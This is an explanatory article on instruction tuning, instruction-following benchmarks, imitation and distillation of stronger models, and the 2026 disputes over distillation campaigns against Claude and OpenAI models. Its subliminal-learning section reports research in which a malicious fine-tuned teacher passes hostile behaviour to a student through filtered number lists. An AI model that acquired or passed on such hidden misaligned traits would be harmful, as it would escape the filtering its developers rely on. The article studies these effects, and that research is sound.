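The similarity measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. All six words of "Write a poem about the sea" appear in the same order in the seven-word instruction "Write a short poem about the sea". A common version of the formula gives 2 × 6 / (6 + 7) = 0.92, so the program would reject the second instruction.

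Wang and colleagues ran this process with the largest GPT-3 and obtained 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. They then trained GPT-3 on them for two passes. On the 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, they used ROUGE-L again, this time to compare the model's answers with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 37.9 |
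| GPT-3 tuned on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| An early InstructGPT model, trained with SFT only | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The researchers also wrote 252 practical requests, for tasks such as drafting emails, and themselves judged the models' responses. The Self-Instruct model gave an acceptable response only 5 percentage points less often than the early InstructGPT model.

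GPT-3's improvement in ROUGE-L from 6.8 to 39.9 probably exaggerates how much it learned about doing tasks. Before tuning, it usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop, which lowers the score sharply when the reference answer is short. The untuned T5 model, with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 25.7. Much of GPT-3's gain may have come from giving an answer in the right form and then stopping.

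The generated data also contained many errors. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Training on these data still helped, perhaps because flawed examples usually had the right format, but correct answers helped more. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, the tuned GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings. In 2023, Alpaca applied the same idea with a stronger model generating the data from the start.

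Because Self-Instruct uses only the model and the starting tasks, its output probably favours tasks that are common in the pre-training text. To avoid this in programming, *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) starts each exercise from a different Python function, taken from a large public collection of code and filtered for quality. The base model lists the programming concepts in the function, then writes a new exercise that uses them, at a randomly chosen difficulty.

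### Amount, variety and quality

How much data a model needs depends on what the test measures. In the Self-Instruct experiments, human ratings on the practical requests improved up to about 16,000 instructions and then nearly levelled off. On the research tasks, scores levelled off after a few hundred. The practical requests were more varied, so doing well on them may have required broader training.

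Many studies try to find a small subset of the data that works as well as the whole. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares several selection methods and reports that they improve results on tests of knowledge and answer quality. On IFEval, however, which tests instruction following, training on the full data worked best. The study concludes that following instructions depends more on sufficient coverage than on the quality of individual examples. But a larger set usually contains more kinds of instruction as well as more examples, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of size. The results do show that a subset chosen for its effect on one test may be a poor choice for another.

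Public instruction sets often combine several sources for the sake of coverage. One mixture from 2025 has 122,806 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | How the pairs were made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | Model-generated instructions with answers from GPT-4 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 55,793 | Research tasks with written instructions |
| Dolly | 15,011 | Requests and answers written by people |

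### Training on scrambled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, assembled this mixture to test whether instructions need to be well written. They damaged some instructions by removing common words such as "the", or by shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. They left the rest of the prompt and the response unchanged. They then trained four Llama and Qwen base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on versions of the mixture with 0% to 100% of the instructions damaged.

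Damaging the training instructions did little harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.8 without tuning, 78.1 after training on clean instructions and 78.6 after training on damaged ones. When the test instructions were also damaged, the three scores were 68.5, 71.4 and 72.8.

Training on clean instructions sometimes made a model less robust to damaged ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the smallest Qwen model scored 54.9 on damaged instructions before any tuning. Tuning on clean instructions lowered this to 50.6, while tuning on a mixture with half the instructions damaged left it at 54.8. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that damaged instructions in training stop a model from relying too much on particular phrasings. Most of the other differences were under one point, and results on a third test, which covers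 school mathematics, are hard to interpret because scores rose as damage to the test instructions increased from 25% to 100%.

These results do not necessarily contradict FLAN, where removing the instructions from training seriously harmed performance. Damaged instructions still contain most of their words, and even a fully shuffled request to translate a sentence into French includes "translate" and "French". The main tests also placed worked examples in the prompt, which FLAN's did not, so a model could often identify the task without the instruction. The noise experiment is good evidence that training still works when the data contains typing errors and clumsy wording, but it does not show that a model can learn to follow instructions without seeing meaningful ones.

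### Data for agents

Much recent instruction data is for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands or using other software. The response in a training pair is then a trace, a record of everything the model did and the output it received. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100,000 such traces and more than 100 experiments on how to choose them.

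They first compared 95 sources of tasks. For each source, they trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 traces of another model, usually GLM-4.7, attempting the tasks. They ranked the sources by results on three tests and kept the best four. The table shows results for two of the tests. In SWE-Bench Verified, the agent must fix real software faults, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it does varied work at a command line.

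| Source of training tasks | Type of task | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Smith | Synthetic software faults | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| SuperUser | Computer questions from a public forum | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Tezos | Forum questions about a cryptocurrency platform | 16.3% | 9.4% |
| IssueTasks | Synthetic software faults | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| AgentTuning-OS (ranked last) | Not among the chosen sources | 0.0% | 0.4% |

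The source of the tasks made more difference than any later choice in the process. The best source also depended on the skill being tested, with software faults helping most with fixing software and forum questions helping most at the command line. A mixture of all four, still with 10,000 traces, did well on both tests, scoring 29.3% on the first, slightly below the best single source, and 8.2% on the second.

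More variety did not always help. In a larger experiment with 100,000 traces and a 32-billion-parameter model, eight sources did about as well as four, and sixteen did worse on all three tests. The additional sources had ranked lower in the first comparison, so their tasks were probably less useful.

The evidence on difficulty is less clear. Raoof and colleagues used the length of GPT-5's answer to estimate how hard a task was. Choosing the tasks with the longest answers gave an average score of 17.4, compared with 14.1 for choosing at random. But choosing the tasks with the shortest answers also beat random choice, averaging 16.0, so difficulty alone cannot explain the improvement.

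GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the tests, but a student model trained on its traces averaged only 11.9, compared with 18.2 for one trained on traces from GLM-4.7. Traces from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5 worked about as well as those from GLM-4.7. The experiments do not establish why Codex's traces worked badly. In a related case, further SFT on reasoning from a capable Qwen model made Olmo 3's Think model worse. Developers therefore need to test the responses on the model they plan to train.

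Raoof and colleagues also tried rewriting tasks to make them harder or add constraints, much like Evol-Instruct, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly rewrites instructions into more complex ones. With 10,000 traces, no form of rewriting reliably beat the original tasks. Rewriting became useful at a larger scale, when the team began to run out of tasks. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks brought no clear gain between 31,600 and 100,000 traces. The Tezos source, for example, had only 997 different questions. When the team rewrote these into more than 21,000 versions, scores kept rising over the same range, by 7.7 points on the software test and 5.0 on the command-line test. This time the team also assigned more attempts to tasks that drew long answers from a small GPT-5 model, so the rewriting may not be the only cause.

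The final model, trained from Qwen3 32B, averaged 44.8% on seven agent tests, up from 22.8% before this training. Raoof and colleagues set aside five of the tests while choosing the data, so these play a similar role to FLAN's withheld clusters. Among these five, scores rose from 9.3% to 44.0% in finance and from 6.8% to 47.8% on medical tasks, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a test of programming in several languages. The smaller Qwen3 8B did badly in the software that runs the tests until it had trained on traces, so some of the improvement may come from learning to operate that software.

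### Checking instructions by program

IFEval uses only instructions that a short program can check, which avoids the slowness of human judges and the mistakes of judge models. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) defined 25 types of instruction, including minimum word counts, required keywords, bans on commas and answers entirely in lower case. To make the test's 541 prompts, they added one to three of these instructions to each ordinary request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, and corrected the results by hand.

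IFEval scores a model at two levels, each with a strict and a loose version. The instruction-level score is the share of individual instructions that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. If a model follows two of the three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another, its instruction-level score is 75% and its prompt-level score is 50%. The loose version also accepts a response that passes after asterisks, the first line or the last line are removed, because an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" can make an otherwise correct response fail. This can also let through responses that did not follow the instruction, for instance when removing a line brings a response under its word limit.

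In late 2023 GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of prompts under the strict rule, and Google's PaLM 2 S did so in 43%. By June 2026 Qwen3.5-27B had reached 95.0%, the highest score among the open-weight models listed on LLM Stats.

IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, not whether it is true or useful. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words but doesn't check the name, so a response that names the wrong person can still pass.

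A high IFEval score can also reflect training on the same 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that developers have generated training data from IFEval's list of constraints. Other data sets imitate the style of the test. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024), for example, reproduces a prompt requesting 50 new formatting instructions that a Python function can check.

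To measure how well models handle unfamiliar constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One type requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. The results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 show how the stages of training contribute:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (judged quality) |
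|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Final release | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version with extra reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

After SFT, the model had most of its final IFEval score but followed few of the unfamiliar constraints. For the last row, Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with new training constraints that did not appear in IFBench, and rewarded responses that passed the program's checks. Both constraint scores rose sharply, while the judged quality of replies fell. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tended to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the recipe.

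The same experiments show that transfer between instructions can be limited. Models trained on ranges that did not overlap with the test ranges, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, scored lower than models trained on the test ranges. Wider ranges that included the test values worked at least as well as the test ranges themselves, and a greater variety of constraints also helped. These findings come from reinforcement learning, but they agree with FLAN's result that adding more types of task improves performance on new types.

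Scores on IFBench have since risen. In late November 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was Grok 4.3's 83.3%. The test constraints have been public since 2025, so some of this increase may again come from training on similar material.

Models still have difficulty combining constraints given over a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three constraints from IFBench over 4 to 10 user turns, and the final response must satisfy all of them. It includes only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once in eight attempts, so every task is possible. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 95.0% on IFEval, passed 22.3%, or 37.6% when it could reason before answering. The test did not include the newest models, such as Claude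 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Conversation length had no detectable effect, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The number of constraints had a much larger effect, and most models passed about a third as many tasks with three constraints as with one. This suggests that the main problem was satisfying several constraints at once, rather than losing track of what the user had said earlier.

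Programs can check only some of what users ask for. Xu and colleagues used judge models to check whether responses followed instructions about tone or audience. Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points, but the ranking of models stayed nearly the same. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on what a response must contain and constraints that apply to only part of it, whereas IFEval's apply to the whole response. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers instructions about how to do a task, such as reading each file individually. An agent can write the same final report whether or not it did this, so a check would have to examine the record of its actions.

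## Copying a stronger model's answers cheaply

Self-Instruct had GPT-3 write its own training data. A developer can also collect responses from a stronger model and fine-tune a weaker one on them. This is called imitation, a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". It costs far less than building the teacher, but researchers disagree about how much of the teacher's ability the student gains.

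### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* that imitating a stronger model could be cheap. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model that Meta had released to researchers a month earlier. They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, to write more tasks like the 175 human-written ones from Self-Instruct. This simplified version of the Self-Instruct procedure produced 52,000 different instructions with responses, for less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these pairs took three hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost less than $100 to rent.

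The total of under $600 leaves out what Meta had already spent to pre-train LLaMA, and what OpenAI had already spent to pre-train its model and collect the human feedback that made it follow instructions.

Five students who worked on Alpaca compared its responses with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. The requests came from the Self-Instruct evaluation set and covered topics such as emails, social media posts and office software. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

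With only 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so Alpaca's true win rate could have been from about 43% to 58%. The judges were also members of the team that built Alpaca, and every test was a single request. Even a larger test with independent judges would have missed a good deal, because a preference between two emails is weak evidence of whether either model knows facts, solves mathematical problems or writes working code. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. Its answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's, as were its teacher's.

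The Stanford group allowed only academic use of Alpaca. One reason was that OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing competing models from its outputs.

Another academic team released Vicuna in the same month. The team had fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, at a training cost of around $300. It had GPT-4 score both models' answers to 80 questions and reported that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. This figure is the ratio of their scores, not the share of ChatGPT's abilities that Vicuna matched.

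### High ratings and flat test scores

Results like these led many people to expect that open models would soon match the commercial ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models to imitate ChatGPT, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to LLaMA with 13 billion. They gathered ChatGPT's outputs from public sources, mainly about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, plus 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

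About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it is not a win rate, but the imitation models looked nearly as good as ChatGPT.

Results were very different on tests with checkable answers. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU for general knowledge, Natural Questions for facts found in Wikipedia and HumanEval for programming. Training on the broad ChatGPT data did not improve accuracy on any of them, and sometimes reduced it. Adding more data did not help either, but starting from a larger base model did. The researchers concluded that most of the gap with ChatGPT came from pre-training, and that an imitation set about a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data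 could not close it.

Imitation worked much better on a single narrow task. For this, the researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with no examples in the prompt:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
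| 6,000 generated questions and short answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between it and the larger base model. Gudibande and colleagues explain that an imitation model improves on tasks that its training data cover heavily. Thousands of examples can cover one kind of question well, but they cover each kind thinly when spread over everything people ask ChatGPT.

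The form of the answers probably contributed too. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The generated answers were just a few words long, so a model trained on them learned to reply in the form the test requires. A model trained on conversations tends to reply in sentences, which can be marked wrong even when they contain the right name. Some of the gain from narrow data, and some of the loss from broad data, may therefore reflect format rather than knowledge. The 6,000 generated questions are also unlikely to have included the facts behind most of the test questions, so the student may mostly have learned to state facts already in LLaMA.

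The crowd workers missed the factual errors because the imitators had learned to sound like ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's response with ChatGPT's response to the same prompt. The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second response to each prompt:

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | After 150 million tokens of imitation | ChatGPT, second response |
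|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one case, ChatGPT and the imitator both explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, each with an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right, but the imitator's was wrong throughout. A rater would need to know the subject or look it up to tell them apart. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers'. This also weakens the evidence for Vicuna.

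The imitators did learn some useful behaviour from ChatGPT. They produced less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline certain requests. Gudibande and colleagues therefore recommend imitation to anyone who has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying for human-written responses. They tried only plain SFT on easily collected data, and they acknowledge that a teacher might contribute more in other ways, such as by judging the student's responses during reinforcement learning.

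### Copying written-out reasoning

*Orca* (2023), published by Microsoft Research within weeks, was the first challenge to this conclusion. It trained LLaMA 13B on several million responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4, many of which explained their answers step by step. The resulting model scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and about level with ChatGPT. The data set was much larger than those in the False Promise study, and the explanations showed the student model how to reach an answer.

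Reasoning models took this much further. They write out long chains of working before they answer, and a student can learn from this text, called a reasoning trace. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek described fine-tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from the development of R1, of which about 600,000 contained reasoning. The students had SFT only, with no reinforcement learning. These are some of their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students:

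| Model | Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on R1's traces | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | SFT on R1's traces | 55.5% |
| Qwen 32B | SFT on R1's traces | 72.6% |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | The teacher | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | A leading model without long reasoning | 9.3% |

The student with 32 billion parameters scored within about seven points of a teacher roughly 20 times its size. It also did much better than the same base model after a long run of reinforcement learning, so copying a good reasoner was more effective for a small developer than training one from scratch. Guessing or imitating the teacher's style could not explain these results, because each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a confident tone earns no points.

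Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), found that 1,000 reasoning traces can be enough to raise a model's score substantially. They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality from a pool of 59,000, collected traces from a Google Gemini model and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when a program made the model keep thinking when it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, only slightly above the 50.0% from the chosen 1,000. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little, but a rise of seven or more problems is substantial.

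A thousand worked solutions are too few to teach a model mathematics. Qwen2.5 had probably learned most of what it needed in pre-training, which included a lot of mathematical text, and it learned from the traces to work at length, check its steps and try again. This fits the view in the False Promise study that a student needs a strong base model, but not the claim that imitation fails to improve problem solving. The base models and the training data both changed between 2023 and 2025, and neither DeepSeek nor the s1 team trained the old LLaMA models on the new traces, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

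Learning one fact rarely helps a model with another. A sentence about Tanzania's capital does not help it name Kenya's, whereas a trace that shows how to solve one equation can help it solve others. The pessimistic conclusion of 2023 therefore still seems right for broad factual knowledge.

Training agents on other models' traces also gives uneven results. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, it helped much more on some held-out tests than on others, and the highest-scoring teacher produced a weak student.

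To test how much the exact wording of a reasoning trace matters, OpenAI trained some student models on full traces and others on high-level summaries of them. The experiment covered programming and defensive computer security, and the training used SFT and a short run of reinforcement learning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the student models trained on full traces did better. This helps explain why several companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it.

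### Letting the teacher grade the student's own text

In ordinary imitation, the student model trains only on the teacher's text. When it later generates a response, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes it was never trained to correct. The problem grows with the length of the response, since an early error can disrupt everything after it.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the responses during training. The teacher then reads each one and computes the probability that it would have given to every token. Training lowers the average of this quantity over the student's tokens:

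ln P(token | student) − ln P(token | teacher)

Suppose the student writes a wrong step in a proof. It gave the first token of that step a probability of 0.5, and the teacher would have given it 0.01. The difference in log probability is ln 50 (about 3.9), so the update pushes the student strongly away from that token. Where the two models give a token the same probability, the difference is zero. This method gives the student a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives one score for the whole response.

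The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two approaches on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on a teacher's outputs:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | n/a |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave the better result with a tenth of the computing. A fixed set of a teacher's answers evidently leaves out much of what a student can learn from the teacher. Xiaomi's multi-specialist training sequence, introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash, ends with a stage of on-policy distillation.

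The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote. A company can easily get these from its own models or from ones with public weights, but commercial services do not normally provide them. Nathan Lambert makes the same point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) and describes most of what people now call distillation as training on synthetic data. An outsider copying a closed model is therefore largely limited to the weaker method of training on text the model writes.

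### Traits that the data do not show

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also acquire traits of its teacher that the training text does not appear to contain.

In their main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removed every response that contained anything other than numbers in the right format. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it in various ways for its favourite animal. It chose the owl about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls showed no comparable change.

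Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait, using a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining output still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

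The lists probably did not contain a hidden message about owls that models could read, because the trait did not carry over when the researchers put the lists in the prompt as in-context examples, and language models could not reliably detect it in the data. It also generally failed to pass between models with different starting weights. For instance, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on a Qwen model. The trait did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

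A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with identical weights, and that extra training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output will then differ from the student's by about J × d, where J is a matrix that records how quickly each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights move by

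s = η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

d · s = η × |J × d|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher on any input, whether a list of numbers or a photograph. If the teacher's change d increased its preference for owls, the student's change will tend to do the same. If the two models start from different weights, J × d no longer describes the difference between them, and the argument fails.

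The proof covers a single small training step, whereas real training takes many, so the experiments are still needed to show that the effect is large enough to matter. This matters in practice because developers often train a new model on the outputs of an earlier one from the same family, and filtering those outputs for bad content may not keep out a bad trait. There is much less reason to expect hidden traits to pass from one company's model to another's if the companies pre-trained their models separately.

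### The 2026 dispute

In February 2026, imitation became a matter of international politics. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms of service:

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of responses, alternatives to politically sensitive answers |
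| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself and that developers routinely use it on their own models. It objects to unauthorised use, and argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

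Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covered a broader range of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The three-month total is over nine times the February total for all three companies. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that OpenAI had also stopped an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

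The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the strongest claim in a joint advisory of September 2026. They said that distillation is the core of the development strategy of six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI), and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

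However, the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* dates a test of it to the same month. Claude Opus 4.1 also came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in late September. R1 had been public since January, before any Claude model on the list was released. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, or they may have merged records from several periods. These errors don't disprove the campaigns, but they make the list unreliable as evidence of what the original R1 learned from.

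The accused have denied at least some of this. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called similar charges in a White House memo in the spring "pure slander". DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They added that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text from other companies' models.

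Even if every reported exchange took place, the totals measure how much data the companies collected, not how much their models improved. The three agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central. Scale and sophistication are reasonable evidence that the companies found the data valuable, but a company may collect a lot of cheap data for a modest gain.

Lambert tried to estimate the benefit when the February accusations appeared. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to noticeably affect its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens combined. This is several times the SFT data for Olmo 3 and could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He still doubts that it was crucial, partly because a strong teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and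 finding out which ones help takes research.

His other main argument is that the best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning. Most of the computing for this goes into having the model generate its own attempts, which another company's model cannot do for it. Interconnects also describes access to a strong model as a substitute for scarce chips, since a developer can pay for outputs as it needs them instead of buying the hardware to generate its own. In his view, the Chinese companies would still have to do most of the hard work, and distillation saves them some time and money.

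The argument is strong against the idea that a company can simply copy its way to a leading model, but weaker against the claim that distillation helps a lot, because a teacher can contribute to reinforcement learning without writing the student's attempts. Anthropic reports that some requests were for Claude to grade responses, and that others can generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for the student. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader during a live training run, but grades collected in advance can also be used to train a scoring model. If 1,000 traces can nearly double a competition score, as in s1, then 150,000 exchanges could matter for a skill the student lacks, though DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own.

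Policy analysts are similarly divided. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls unauthorised distillation "a strategic vulnerability for the U.S. AI ecosystem" and sees it as one reason Chinese developers can follow US ones more quickly. In July, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting AI models further. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company is following others quickly or innovating independently, and a company can do both.

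Sources also disagree about whether models built this way keep the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic argues that they are unlikely to, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) adds that developers have released such models without protections in proportion to their abilities. It gives the example of Zhipu, which it says distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. The False Promise study found that imitators did pick up ChatGPT's refusals. Both can be right, because a student learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals. General conversations contain some, but a set of successful coding tasks would have few. If a safeguard is a filter that runs outside the teacher model, a student cannot learn it from the teacher's answers.

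By October, Anthropic had introduced new defences and reported early evidence that they had cut the number of reasoning tokens taken by about 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This count can include only the activity that Anthropic detects. The effect on students is also hard to predict. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer obtains and how much computing is available for training. If gains level off as data grow, as they did in s1, a tenfold cut could reduce the benefit by much less than 90%.

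The defences can harm other users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that a customer may have to pay for a legitimate request that they block. OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which reports that in internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

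The most direct way to settle the argument would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data, but only the accused companies could do that. The new defences may provide a rougher test. If distillation is as central as the US agencies believe, and the defences work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI report, the six companies' next models should fall further behind the leading American ones. Changes in chip supply and in the companies' own research would also affect the gap, so even a clear change could have more than one explanation.

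## Side effects on the outputs

Instruction tuning also changes a model's answers in ways developers did not intend. An instruct model usually gives less varied answers than its base model, and its confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. It may agree too readily with the user and can lose facts or skills it had before. It is often hard to tell which stage of post-training caused a given change.

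### Which stage is responsible?

Most studies compare a base model with the released instruct model, which has usually had preference training or reinforcement learning as well as SFT. For example, *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested whether seeing a word again helps a model classify it as living or nonliving. In all seven base models, repetition made the right answer more probable, however many other words came in between. In most of the instruct models, the benefit shrank with distance, and in the largest Qwen2.5 model it became a disadvantage. Only some of these instruct models had preference training, so the comparison can't show whether SFT was the cause.

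Some developers release a copy of the model after each stage, as the Allen Institute for AI did for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Comparing these copies shows what each stage added to the one before, but not what DPO would have done without SFT first. Including instruction data in midtraining, as in OLMo 2, can also hide part of the effect of SFT.

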